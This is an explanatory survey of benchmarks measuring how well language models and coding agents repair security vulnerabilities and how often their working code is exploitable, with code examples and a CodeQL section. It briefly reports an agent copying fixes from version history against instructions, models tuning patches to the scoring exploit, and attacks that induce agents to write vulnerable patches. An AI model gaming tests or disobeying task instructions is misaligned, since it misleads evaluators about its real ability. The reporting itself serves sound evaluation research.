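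Under these conditions, Codex with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 43.8% of the vulnerabilities. The same agent with the slightly older DeepSeek V4 Flash had passed 80.4% on *PatchEval-Verified*. Tran and colleagues do not say whether they used the original or the revised tests, so stricter tests may explain part of the difference.

Missing information could explain much of the difference even if the tests were the same. When Wei and colleagues withheld the CVE details and the example repair from Gemini 2.5 Pro, its successes fell from 52 to 29. Without a description of what an attacker can do, a model given only the function has to find the flaw before fixing it, and may instead repair something harmless.

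Tran and colleagues designed their own system to avoid settling on a wrong diagnosis too early. One agent traces how data reaches the function, another infers what the developers meant the code to allow, and a third writes and runs its own exploit. Further agents then combine their findings and patches. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the system repaired 121 of the 169 vulnerabilities (71.6%), compared with 57.4% for a single agent using the same model. One other patch stopped the exploit but broke a functional test, and in the remaining 47 cases the system did not stop the exploit.

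### Why the rates differ so widely

The table gives the best result from each evaluation. The percentages are not a ranking, because the systems had different tasks and different amounts of help.

| Evaluation | Vulnerabilities | System and information | Stopped the exploit | Also passed functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Maamari | 64 in Java | One prompt with the code and type of weakness | 80 of 319 patches (25%) | 79 (25%) |
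| Wang and colleagues | 23 in Python | SWE-agent with the code but no description | 6 of 23 (26%) | Not tested |
| Wei and colleagues | 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | SWE-agent with the description and function | 61 of 230 (27%) | 53 (23%) |
| Bui and colleagues | 100 in Python | OpenHands with the lines to change and test commands | 51 of 100 (51%) | 43 (43%) |
| Tran and colleagues | 169 from PatchEval | Several agents with the function but no description | 122 of 169 (72%) | 121 (72%) |
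| *PatchEval-Verified* | 230 from PatchEval | Codex with the description | 193 of 230 (84%) | Not reported separately |

**Agents and feedback.** In Bui and colleagues' evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 passed both tests on 5 of 100 vulnerabilities when it had to write a patch in one go, and on 43 when it worked through the OpenHands agent. In PatchEval, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 52 vulnerabilities from a single prompt and 49 through OpenHands.

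Feedback probably explains much of this contrast. Bui and colleagues told their agents to pass both the exploit test and the functional tests, and gave them the commands for validating a patch, so an agent could see a patch fail and try again. In PatchEval's standard setting, neither the models nor the agents saw the validation results. When Wei and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of such feedback, OpenHands rose from 49 repairs to 129. Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own rose from 52 to 122, so much of the benefit did not require an agent. These gains count against Al-Maamari's expectation that refining failed patches would achieve little.

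The answer format may have widened the gap in Bui and colleagues' results. An agent edits the files directly, but without one the model had to write a diff, which lists the changed lines with their exact positions. A mistake in those positions can make a correct repair unusable.

The models in PatchEval saw the result of the same exploit test later used to score them, so they could keep adjusting a patch until that particular attack failed. A success may therefore show only that the patch blocks that attack. On *PatchBench* (2026), the top three agents stopped more than 97% of the original exploits but solved fewer than 60% of the tasks under broader checks.

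Language models repair more vulnerabilities when told where the flaw is, but explaining the vulnerability helps more. In PatchEval, three models given the vulnerable function repaired 46.3 vulnerabilities on average. Giving them the exact lines to change raised this to 54.3, while pointing them to the wrong part of the function lowered it to 42.7. When agents had to find the function themselves, SWE-agent's repairs fell from 53 to 32 and OpenHands's from 49 to 43.

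Providing a working exploit can also help models repair vulnerabilities. Tran and colleagues tested LoopRepair, an existing tool for C and C++, on 35 vulnerabilities with and without a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC). With GPT-5.6 Luna, it repaired 17 with the PoC and 11 without it. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it repaired 18 with the PoC and 16 without it. LoopRepair is designed to use a PoC, so removing it may reduce the tool's repair rate more than it would for a tool designed to work without one. Still, repair rates on benchmarks that supply an exploit will tend to be higher than most developers should expect for new vulnerabilities, because public exploits are uncommon. Tran and colleagues cite research in which only 4.1% of about 76,000 CVEs had a public exploit within a year of disclosure.

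**Language and type of flaw.** The mix of vulnerabilities in a dataset affects the overall score, even with the same model and instructions. In PatchEval, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 26 vulnerabilities in JavaScript but only 8 in Python, although at least 64 of the 230 were in Python. The gap may reflect the kinds of flaw in each group more than the languages. A dataset with many infinite loops and few input validation flaws would have given Al-Maamari's model a much better overall score.

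Public fixes can end up in a model's training data, so a model may reproduce a fix from memory without identifying the flaw. Vul4J's vulnerabilities date from 2012 to 2021, so their fixes had been public for years when Al-Maamari ran the tests. As Al-Maamari argues, the low success rate suggests that memory did not help much, but it may still have helped in individual cases. The problem could be greater for the recent PatchEval results. PatchEval's newest CVEs are from 2025, and models released in 2026 may have trained on fixes that did not exist when developers trained the models in the original evaluation.

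Success rates from small benchmarks are imprecise. If the 23 CVEs in *VulnRepairEval* were a random sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro's five successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%. DeepSeek R1 had four successes, which is almost no evidence that Gemini is better at repair. PatchEval's 230 cases give much narrower ranges of 18% to 29% for the best original result and 79% to 88% for the best revised one, so chance cannot explain the rise between them.

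These ranges account only for random variation, but none of the samples was random. Researchers kept vulnerabilities they could reproduce, often those with a public exploit or a test from the maintainers. For 770 of PatchEval's 1,000 CVEs, no attempt produced a working exploit test within its two-hour limit. If flaws that are hard to reproduce are also hard to repair, even the lowest of these success rates may be too high for vulnerabilities in general.

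## How often is newly generated code that works also exploitable?

In one benchmark of nine models from 2024, attacks succeeded against 38% to 50% of each model's working functions. In another, attacks succeeded against about half of the working web applications that models wrote in early 2025. Some newer systems do better. Both benchmarks use tasks that invite security mistakes, so these rates do not apply to generated code in general.

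Because new code has no known exploit to replay, the designers prepared attacks for each task before any model wrote a program.

### Functions that need an unstated precaution

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 such tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 types of weakness. The model receives a function's name and inputs, a description of what the function should do and, in some tasks, a few examples. Every task involves an operation that an attacker could abuse, such as opening a file, but no description mentions security. Peng and colleagues also avoided variable names containing "safe" or "unsafe", to imitate a developer who isn't thinking about attacks. They kept the functions simple so that models would seldom fail for reasons unrelated to security.

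One task concerns a website that redirects visitors to an address supplied by the user. A simplified version might read:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlparse

def redirect_target(url, domain):
    """Return url if it belongs to domain or a subdomain.
    Otherwise return "/"."""
```

The description includes the requirement that the address belong to the site, but no warning that someone may try to disguise an outside address. If the check misses a disguised address, an attacker can send a link that starts at a trusted shop's site and redirects to a fake login page.

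Each task has functional and security tests. The security tests run the function on hostile input and check for harmful outcomes, which do not always appear in the return value. Peng and colleagues set a time limit to catch attacks that try to make a program hang, and they compile C code with a sanitizer to detect memory errors. For SQL injection, in which input becomes part of a database command, they check whether the attack changed data it should not have.

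### Why each task has two reference solutions

Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions to every task. One passes all the tests. The other passes all the functional tests but fails at least one security test. For the redirect function, the insecure solution could be:

```python
    host = urlparse(url).hostname or ""
    return url if host.endswith(domain) else "/"
```

With `example.com` as the domain, this version accepts `https://shop.example.com/` and rejects `https://other.org/`, as it should. But it also accepts `https://notexample.com/`, which anyone could register, because that name ends with the same letters. The secure solution requires either the exact domain or a dot in front of it:

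```python
    host = urlparse(url).hostname or ""
    ok = host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)
    return url if ok else "/"
```

Both solutions get the same result on the functional tests, as did the three versions of the download function, so these tests cannot detect the flaw.

The secure solution passes both the functional and the security tests, so the task can be done safely and the security tests don't reject every program. A model whose program works but is exploitable could therefore have met both requirements.

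The evaluation measures how often a model writes the insecure version, which the pair doesn't show. The secure solution may also be open to attacks that the tests don't cover. For example, the simplified secure solution above accepts `https://other.org\.example.com/`. Python takes everything between `https://` and the next forward slash as the host name, but browsers treat the backslash as a forward slash and go to `other.org`.

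### Counting programs that work and are secure

A model can write a different program each time it gets the same task, so evaluators usually collect several. Suppose a model writes n programs for a task, of which c pass the functional tests and s pass both the functional and the security tests. The usual measure of functionality, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts works:

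pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n−c, k) counts the choices that contain no working program. The fraction is therefore the chance of choosing only failures. Replacing c with s gives the functional-and-secure rate:

functional-and-secure rate = 1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k)

A third measure considers only the working programs. It gives the chance that at least one of k working programs is also secure:

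secure share among working programs = 1 − C(c−s, k) / C(c, k)

At k = 1 this is s ÷ c. Benchmarks average each measure over their tasks, but the average for the third measure excludes any task for which too few programs worked. *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this third measure secure@pass-k, which is easy to confuse with secure-pass@k, the functional-and-secure rate.

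If a model writes ten programs, six work and three of those six are also secure, the results are:

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 | 1 − 0/252 = 1.0 |
| Functional-and-secure rate | 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 | 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92 |
| Secure share among working programs | 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 | 1 − 0/6 = 1.0 |

At k = 1, half of the working programs are exploitable. At k = 5, the difference between the first two measures falls from 0.3 to 0.08 for the same ten programs, and the secure share rises to 100%. This is because only three working programs are insecure, so any five working programs must include a secure one.

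A high score at k = 5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs are secure. A developer who has only functional tests can discard the programs that don't work, but has to pick from the rest at random. In the example, any five programs include at least one that works, so the developer always has a working program to pick, but the chance that it is secure is only 0.5, even though the score at k = 5 is 0.92. Results at k = 1 are closer to what happens when people accept code because it passes its tests.

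### Results for single functions

Peng and colleagues had each model write 100 programs per task. GPT-4o did best on a single attempt (k = 1), with 80.8% of its programs working and 50.2% both working and secure. So 62% of its working programs were secure (50.2 / 80.8) and 38% were exploitable. The exploitable share of working programs was 50% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and between 38% and 50% for the other seven models.

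Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result in *MACGEN*. They ran the model on the same tasks, with one program per task, and got 80.7% and 50.4%.

More attempts helped less than the invented example might suggest. The difference between GPT-4o's two rates fell from 31 percentage points at k = 1 to 23 at k = 50, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 35 to 37. A large k hides insecure programs when a model writes both secure and insecure versions of the same function, but not when it makes the same mistake almost every time. With 100 programs per task and k = 50, a model scores above 99% on a task if seven programs both work and are secure. Gemini averaged 52%, so it wrote fewer than seven such programs on close to half of the tasks, if not more.

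### Secure because it does nothing

Security scores are as misleading on their own as functional scores. An empty patch can pass every functional test without fixing the vulnerability. A redirect function that always returns `"/"` can pass every security test because it never sends anyone to an attacker's site, even though it also never sends anyone to the right page.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, note that most earlier work on training or steering models towards secure code tested whether code works and whether it is secure on different tasks. Such tests do not show how often working code is exploitable. A model could do well on ordinary programming exercises, which rarely involve files, passwords or user input, and do well on the security tasks by avoiding the risky operation.

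SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code, made CodeLlama-7B much more secure without reducing its functionality in its developers' evaluation, which measured security and functionality on separate benchmarks. On CWEval's tasks, Peng and colleagues found that the training cut the share of working programs from 30.8% to 15.4% and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. They suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code. Among working programs, the secure share rose slightly, from 45% to 48%, so that measure alone would also have made the training look beneficial.

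A security score can rise because more programs fail to compile. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of prompting models and calculated the security score only over programs that compiled. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was given its tasks directly, 110 of its 119 programs compiled and 54 of those passed the security tests, a score of 49%. With SecGuide, which adds security guidelines to the prompt, only 80 compiled and 56 of those passed, a score of 70%. Almost all of the increase came from the smaller denominator, and the number of programs that were both working and secure fell from 51 to 35.

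The functional-and-secure rate avoids these distortions because it is the share of all generated programs that pass both the functional and the security tests. But a low rate can mean either that the model writes broken code or that it writes working code that is exploitable, so the share of programs that work needs to be reported with it.

### Complete web applications

An isolated function lacks much of what makes real programs vulnerable, such as logins, stored data and requests that depend on each other. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing complete web backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 scenarios with each of 14 programming environments, which span six languages and are mostly web frameworks, such as Django for Python.

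The evaluators start the finished application and send it requests, as a browser or phone app would. Functional tests check that the responses match the specification. The evaluators then attack the application with exploits that security experts wrote for each scenario. Because these tests work from outside the application, the same requests can test a calculator written in Go and one written in Python.

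Vero and colleagues use a calculator application as an example. In Python, the shortest way to evaluate an expression is to pass it to the built-in function `eval`. The application then returns 4 for `2+2` and passes the functional tests. But `eval` runs any Python expression, so an attacker can submit one that executes a command on the server and take control of the application.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 produced a working application for about 60% of the tasks, the highest rate of any model tested. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest rate of applications that were both working and secure, at about 35%. On average, the exploits succeeded against roughly half of the working applications.

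Patir and colleagues later ran two models on both benchmarks, generating one program per task. Their BaxBench results are the most recent in this comparison. However, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini is a small model, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. The last column shows the share of working programs that failed a security test.

| Benchmark and system | Working | Working and secure | Exploitable among working |
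|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o (Peng and colleagues) | 80.8% | 50.2% | 38% |
| CWEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 84.9% | 51.3% | 40% |
| CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (Patir and colleagues) | 84.9% | 60.5% | 29% |
| CWEval, the same model in Codex (Patir and colleagues) | 96.6% | 91.6% | 5% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-14B (Patir and colleagues) | 12.8% | 3.8% | 70% |
| BaxBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (Patir and colleagues) | 52.6% | 34.2% | 35% |
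| BaxBench, the same model in Codex (Patir and colleagues) | 58.2% | 41.8% | 28% |

When Codex gave the model a file system, a command line and a development environment, only 6 of its 115 working functions on CWEval were exploitable, far below the original rates. Memorization may explain some of that success, since Peng and colleagues published the tasks, tests and reference solutions in early 2025. On BaxBench, the same model and tools still left 64 of 228 working applications open to at least one exploit.

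Scoring security separately from functionality can be very misleading for larger programs, because an exploit cannot succeed against a server that never starts. Only 50 of Qwen2.5-14B's 392 applications worked, and 35 of those were exploitable. If an evaluator counted every application that did not work as secure, Qwen would score 91% for security and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini only 82%, although GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote 134 working, secure applications and Qwen wrote 15. Patir and colleagues avoid standalone security rates for this reason.

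### How far the rates apply

The rates on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. A CWEval task tests for one type of weakness, so a function that passes may still contain a flaw of another type. A BaxBench application may be tested with exploits for several types, and it counts as exploitable if any of them succeeds.

The exploitable share also depends on which tasks a model completes. Qwen's 70% comes from 50 applications and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's 35% from 206, so the two models were largely judged on different tasks. If those 206 were independent samples, the 35% would have a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because all 206 come from the same 28 scenarios and a model that makes a mistake in one framework may repeat it in the others.

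*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 380,800 programs, which 32 models wrote for CWEval's tasks. The models came from seven families and included GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. The newest models did not close the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure in any of the families. Most models had their highest rate of vulnerabilities in C, and the same type of weakness could be common in one language and rare in another. A single average for generated code is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular project.

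All these rates also count each working but insecure program once, however serious its flaw. Log injection remained a problem in most of the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested. A program with this flaw writes a user's input to its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. That can mislead someone investigating a break-in, but it is usually much less serious than the calculator's flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on the server.

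## Do coding agents leave vulnerabilities behind in existing projects?

Coding agents often leave vulnerabilities behind when they build a feature that a human developer once implemented insecurely. In three benchmarks built from such features, the best system's working code failed a security check about half to three quarters of the time. Evidence about ordinary changes is much weaker.

Unlike a model writing an isolated function, a coding agent working in an existing project can read how the rest of the code handles passwords or file names, and it can run the project's tests. But nobody has asked it for a security fix, and its code is accepted if it passes the project's functional tests.

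### Turning an old fix into a feature request

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from past security fixes in Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting a model's code with little review. The first release had 200 tasks. The 2026 version has 186, from 100 projects, and covers 79 types of weakness.

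Zhao and colleagues build each task from a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that fixed a vulnerability and changed the tests. They go back to the version just before the fix, where the feature works but is vulnerable. One agent deletes the feature. Another writes a request for it in the style of a GitHub issue, without mentioning security. The second agent is given only the vulnerable code, so its request cannot reveal the fix.

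A request might also be too vague for anyone to arrive at the secure version. A third agent therefore compares each line of the maintainers' fixed feature with the request. If a line goes beyond what the request implies, the process starts again with a larger deletion. Zhao and colleagues then keep a task only if the tests give these results:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
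|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Old, vulnerable feature | pass | fail |
| Maintainers' fixed feature | pass | pass |

An agent that repeats the original developer's mistake falls in the middle row. On average, the maintainers' solution covers 175 lines, and the agent's code has to pass 67 functional tests and three or four security tests.

### A password check that answers too quickly

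One task comes from the web framework Django. The agent has to write `verify_password`, which compares a password typed at login with the stored hash. Zhao and colleagues examined the version that SWE-agent produced with Claude 4 Sonnet. Simplified, it reads:

```python
def verify_password(password, encoded):
    if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
        return False
    return identify_hasher(encoded).verify(password, encoded)
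```

Some accounts have no usable password, for instance because their owners log in through another service. The function correctly returns `False` for these accounts, and the functional tests pass.

The problem is how long it takes. Password hashing is slow by design, to hinder guessing. Django does the same slow work when a username does not exist, so that the delay doesn't reveal which names are real. The agent's version skips that work for accounts without a usable password. An attacker who tries a list of names and gets an unusually fast rejection has found a real account, whose owner then becomes a target for phishing. The maintainers' version avoids this by hashing something anyway:

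```python
    if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
        make_password("unused")  # about as slow as a real check
        return False
```

The paper's diagram of this task labels the security test `test_make_password_calls`, which suggests that the test counts calls to the hashing function instead of measuring time. Counting avoids timing noise but could reject a patch that creates the same delay in another way.

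Zhao and colleagues had five software engineers check all the security tests for this problem. The engineers judged 6.5% of the tests to be tied to the maintainers' own code and thought another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. They then rewrote tests, and the benchmark shrank from 200 tasks to 186.

A leak of usernames is fairly mild, but another agent's code for Wagtail, a system for editing websites, had a more serious flaw. It accepted links that start with `javascript:`, so anyone with an editor's account could plant a link that runs a script in an administrator's browser with the administrator's rights.

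### Results on SusVibes

Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three agents and four models. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent completed the most tasks, with 106 of its 186 solutions (57.0%) passing the functional tests. Only 22 (11.8%) also passed the security tests, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro in the same agent had the most solutions that passed both sets of tests, but led by only two. Across the 12 combinations, between 59% and 86% of working solutions failed the security tests, even though the instructions included a general reminder to follow good security practice.

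The 59% figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands, which completed only a fifth of the tasks and may have completed the safer ones. To check, Zhao and colleagues compared the four models on tasks that all of them had completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did best, with 30% of its solutions secure compared with 18% for Claude 4 Sonnet, though the comparison can cover only a few dozen tasks per agent.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, maintains a leaderboard based on the original 200 tasks. The scores exclude a few tasks whose tests require details that an agent could hardly guess. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code ranked first in September 2026. Of its solutions, 87.2% worked and 37.4% were both working and secure, so 57% of the working solutions were vulnerable. In June, the highest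 secure rate on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%.

The company has a commercial interest in finding that agents write insecure code, but it got similar results when it repeated four of the paper's original experiments. The largest differences were for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 55.0% and 7.5% instead of the paper's 61.0% and 10.5% (Compagna, 2026, *Is AI Coding Safe?*). Differences of a few points between systems may therefore mean little. The 10.5% is also close to the 11.8% on the revised benchmark, so overly strict tests probably weren't the main reason for the low scores.

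Agents can also score well by copying the original fix, which the first release included in each project's version history. Compagna found that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used this history in 163 of the 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. Zhao and colleagues now describe removing the history, but a model may still reproduce a public fix from its training data.

Endor Labs counts a solution as a failure if its automated review concludes that the agent copied or remembered the fix. If remembered fixes counted as passes, Claude Opus 5 would beat Fable 5.1 on security, 46.4% to 41.3%. Under either rule, about half or more of each model's working solutions failed the security tests.

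### Back to the commit that introduced the flaw

The version just before a fix may be much newer than the flaw. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent the project as it was just before the developer introduced the flaw. The benchmark, originally called SecureAgentBench, has 105 tasks, all involving memory errors, from 41 C and C++ projects.

Few projects record when a vulnerability was introduced, so Chen and colleagues first use an algorithm to trace the lines changed in the fix back to a commit that may have introduced it. They then run the proof-of-concept exploit on three versions of the code. The exploit must fail just before the suspected commit, succeed just after it, and fail again after the fix. Only 254 of 4,993 vulnerabilities met these conditions, and later checks reduced them to 105.

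The agent receives the older version and a description of the change the developer was making. A solution counts as correct only if it gives the same results as the developer's version on the project's test suite. It counts as secure if the PoC fails and the static analysis tool Semgrep gives no new warnings. Chen and colleagues label a correct solution "suspicious" if the PoC fails but Semgrep gives a new warning.

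SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It solved 46.7% of the tasks correctly and 23.8% both correctly and securely, so 49% of its correct solutions failed a security check. Some of those may not be vulnerable, since about half of the flagged programs that Chen and colleagues examined by hand were not. But suspicious solutions made up only 4.9% of all solutions across the benchmark, so most of the failures were probably due to the original vulnerability.

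### From one function to a whole source tree

LSCBench, the benchmark in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, has 150 scenarios across seven languages. Of these, 115 come from public CVEs and 35 from flaws that security experts knew from their companies' Java code. Each scenario appears as three tasks, for a total of 450. The agent fills in the affected functions in the first task, writes the affected files in the second, and rebuilds a larger part of the source code, sometimes all of it, in the third. None of the requests mentions security.

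The six models completed 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but their solutions were both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure rate, followed closely by GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions worked on 89.1% of the tasks and were also secure on 24.7%, so 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

In one scenario, Kimi K3 had to write a Java class that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with damaged archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded YAML files with a parser that creates objects of whatever Java classes the file names. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted parser and passed.

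When agents had to write more code, fewer of their solutions worked, but the share that both worked and were secure stayed level or rose between the smallest and largest tasks for every model. The paper's explanation is that the surrounding code leads an agent filling in one function to recreate the old design, including its flaw. But the smallest tasks also have the most detailed instructions, which may leave the agent less freedom to choose a safer design.

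The results depended heavily on the type of flaw. Agents produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, but in only 1 of 144 attempts when it was exposure of private information. They succeeded in 3 of 126 attempts for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses.

A missing bounds check is visible in the code, but which data a user may see is often a policy that somebody has to state, and the LSCBench requests don't state it. Experts checked that each request was compatible with both the vulnerable and the fixed version, but a compatible request doesn't necessarily give an agent enough information to infer the policy. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced a secure solution, and a careful human with only the same request might also fail some of them. The YAML import is different, because nobody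 needs a stated policy to know that an uploaded file shouldn't determine which classes a server creates.

The three benchmarks define security differently:

| Benchmark | The agent's task | A working solution counts as secure if | Best result: working / also secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Rewrite a deleted feature | It passes the maintainers' fix tests, some of them revised | 87.2% / 37.4% (Endor Labs' leaderboard) |
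| SecureVibeBench | Repeat the change that introduced the flaw | The PoC fails and Semgrep gives no new warning | 46.7% / 23.8% |
| LSCBench | Write functions, files or a larger part of the source code | It withstands the prepared attacks on the running program | about 90% / 25.1% |

Only SecureVibeBench checks for flaws other than the one the project had in the past. On the other two, a solution that avoids the old flaw but introduces a new one would usually count as secure. However, SecureVibeBench's wider search produces false alarms.

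### Fixes for ordinary bugs

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of ordinary GitHub issues that were not chosen for their security risks. In *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench patches that pass every test but contain vulnerable code, which they call "functionally correct yet vulnerable". An attacker could get all 12 combinations of agent and model they tested to produce such patches. For one kind of information exposure, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time against GPT-5 Mini in OpenHands. This figure measures a deliberate attack and does not estimate how often agents make such mistakes on their own.

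Two studies of patches that agents wrote with no attacker involved reached different results. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) found no vulnerabilities in the files it examined, either before or after agents or maintainers patched them. The code may have been safe, or the check may have missed vulnerabilities. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found vulnerabilities in SWE-bench patches written by four agents, by Llama 3.3 on its own and by the projects' developers. Those in SWE-agent's patches included two command injections and two flaws that let input run as Python code.

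### Why the benchmark rates don't describe average commits

Every SusVibes task involves code where a developer once made a security mistake. Zhao and colleagues narrowed about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes to 186 tasks. Among the public CVEs, LSCBench's designers also favoured those with larger fixes in larger projects, because they expected them to be harder. Most changes to a project are probably less dangerous than these tasks, since many never touch a password, a file name or a web address.

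The overall rate depends on how common the dangerous changes are:

share of accepted changes that are vulnerable = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the fraction of accepted changes that resemble the benchmark tasks, a is the fraction of those changes that are vulnerable, and b is the fraction of all other accepted changes that are vulnerable. Suppose a is 79%, as for Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, and b is zero. Then about 0.8% of accepted changes are vulnerable if 1% resemble the benchmark tasks, and about 8% are if 10% do.

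None of the three benchmark studies measured p, so their results cannot be converted into a rate for average commits. Even a rate of 0.8% would matter to a busy project, because accepting 1,000 changes from agents in a year would add about eight vulnerabilities. The true number could also be higher than the formula gives with b at zero, because agents make mistakes in other places and the benchmarks' tests mostly check for one known flaw.

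### Would people do better?

Chen and colleagues wanted to find out whether agents repeat human mistakes in the same situation. But the 105 tasks were all chosen from cases where the original developers had introduced a vulnerability, so the developers' failure rate was 100% and almost anyone who tried again would do better.

Suppose developers make a security mistake in 5% of the sensitive features they write. If the mistakes are random slips, a second group of developers given only the failed features would again fail about 5% of the time. If nearly everyone gets those particular features wrong, the second group might fail 90% of the time. An agent that failed on 79% of the same features would be far worse than the second group in the first case, but somewhat better in the second.

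A human baseline therefore needs several developers to attempt each task without having seen the fix, using the same request, repository and tools as the agents. Evaluators would then run the same hidden tests on their code. None of the three benchmark studies had a new group of developers attempt its tasks. To learn about average commits, researchers would also need to take a random sample of changes by people and agents and test both with the same attacks.

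The closest comparisons use developers' existing patches. Chen and colleagues counted 4.9% of the agents' solutions as suspicious when they compared the code before and after each change, but 2.6% when they compared the agents' code with the developers' version. Developers' code evidently triggered some warnings too, but many such warnings are false alarms. The study of SWE-bench patches found command injection and other types of flaw in both developers' and agents' work, though in different places in the code. That comparison was also uneven, because the developers' patches had already been through their projects' review and the agents' had not.

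## Can static analysis replace running an exploit?

Static analysis cannot replace running an exploit. Researchers who read generated programs by hand found that static analysers had missed between a fifth and nine tenths of the flaws, and that some alerts were false. Static analysis is still useful where nobody can run the program or write an exploit, and an alert can show where to attack a patch again.

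### From a web request to an open file

CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, turns a program's source code into a database that people can query. Many of its security queries look for a route from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. A barrier is a check that makes the data safe and ends the route.

The download function `serve` contains a sink, the call to `open`, but no source. In a web application, another function would pass it the name from the request:

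```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    return serve(request.args["name"])
```

A simplified CodeQL query for path traversal could read:

```ql
module PathTraversal implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n) { n instanceof RemoteFlowSource }
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n) {
    n = any(FileSystemAccess f).getAPathArgument()
  }
  predicate isBarrier(DataFlow::Node n) {
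    n = DataFlow::BarrierGuard<prefixCheck/3>::getABarrierNode()
  }
}
module Flow = TaintTracking::Global<PathTraversal>;

from DataFlow::Node source, DataFlow::Node sink
where Flow::flow(source, sink)
select sink, source
```

`RemoteFlowSource` covers data from outside, such as web requests, and `FileSystemAccess` covers operations on files. The example omits the definition of `prefixCheck`, which matches calls to `startswith`. The last three lines return every sink that untrusted data can reach, along with the source of that data.

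In the unpatched program, CodeQL follows the requested name in four steps:

1. `request.args["name"]` matches the definition of a source.
2. `download` passes the value to `serve`, where it becomes `name`.
3. `os.path.join` adds it to the folder's path, so `path` now depends on untrusted data.
4. `open(path)` matches the definition of a sink. There is no barrier on the route, so CodeQL raises an alert.

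Nobody had to run the program or think of `../../etc/passwd`.

The patch that deletes every `../` once would still trigger the alert, because the shortened name depends on the request and the query does not treat deletion as a barrier. This alert is correct, since `....//....//etc/passwd` still works. The version that checks the full path calls `startswith`, so the alert disappears. But it would also disappear if the developer forgot `os.sep` and left the neighbouring folder `/srv/uploads_old` exposed, because the query accepts any prefix check, whatever the prefix is.

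If an evaluator analysed `serve` without `download`, the query would find no source and raise no alert, even for the unpatched version. This is a problem for benchmarks made up of isolated functions.

### Matching patterns

A pattern-based detector looks for known patterns in code and doesn't need to trace where the data comes from. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at Meta, called the Insecure Code Detector. It has about 189 patterns for 50 types of weakness in eight languages. Some are regular expressions, which match text, and others are rules for Semgrep or weggli, a tool for C and C++. The detector can check incomplete code that a compiler would reject.

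A static analysis rule might flag every call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text into a buffer without checking that it fits. The rule works on a fragment of a program, but it also flags calls where the buffer is always large enough. Bhatt and colleagues aim to find insecure practices, not specific vulnerabilities, so they would not necessarily consider such an alert a mistake.

CodeQL also has rules that match patterns. One flags incomplete checks of web addresses, such as a call to `endswith` with an address written out in the code. The insecure redirect function, which accepted `notexample.com` as part of `example.com`, has this flaw, but the rule would not match it because the function receives the domain as a parameter.

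### The 40% figure for Copilot

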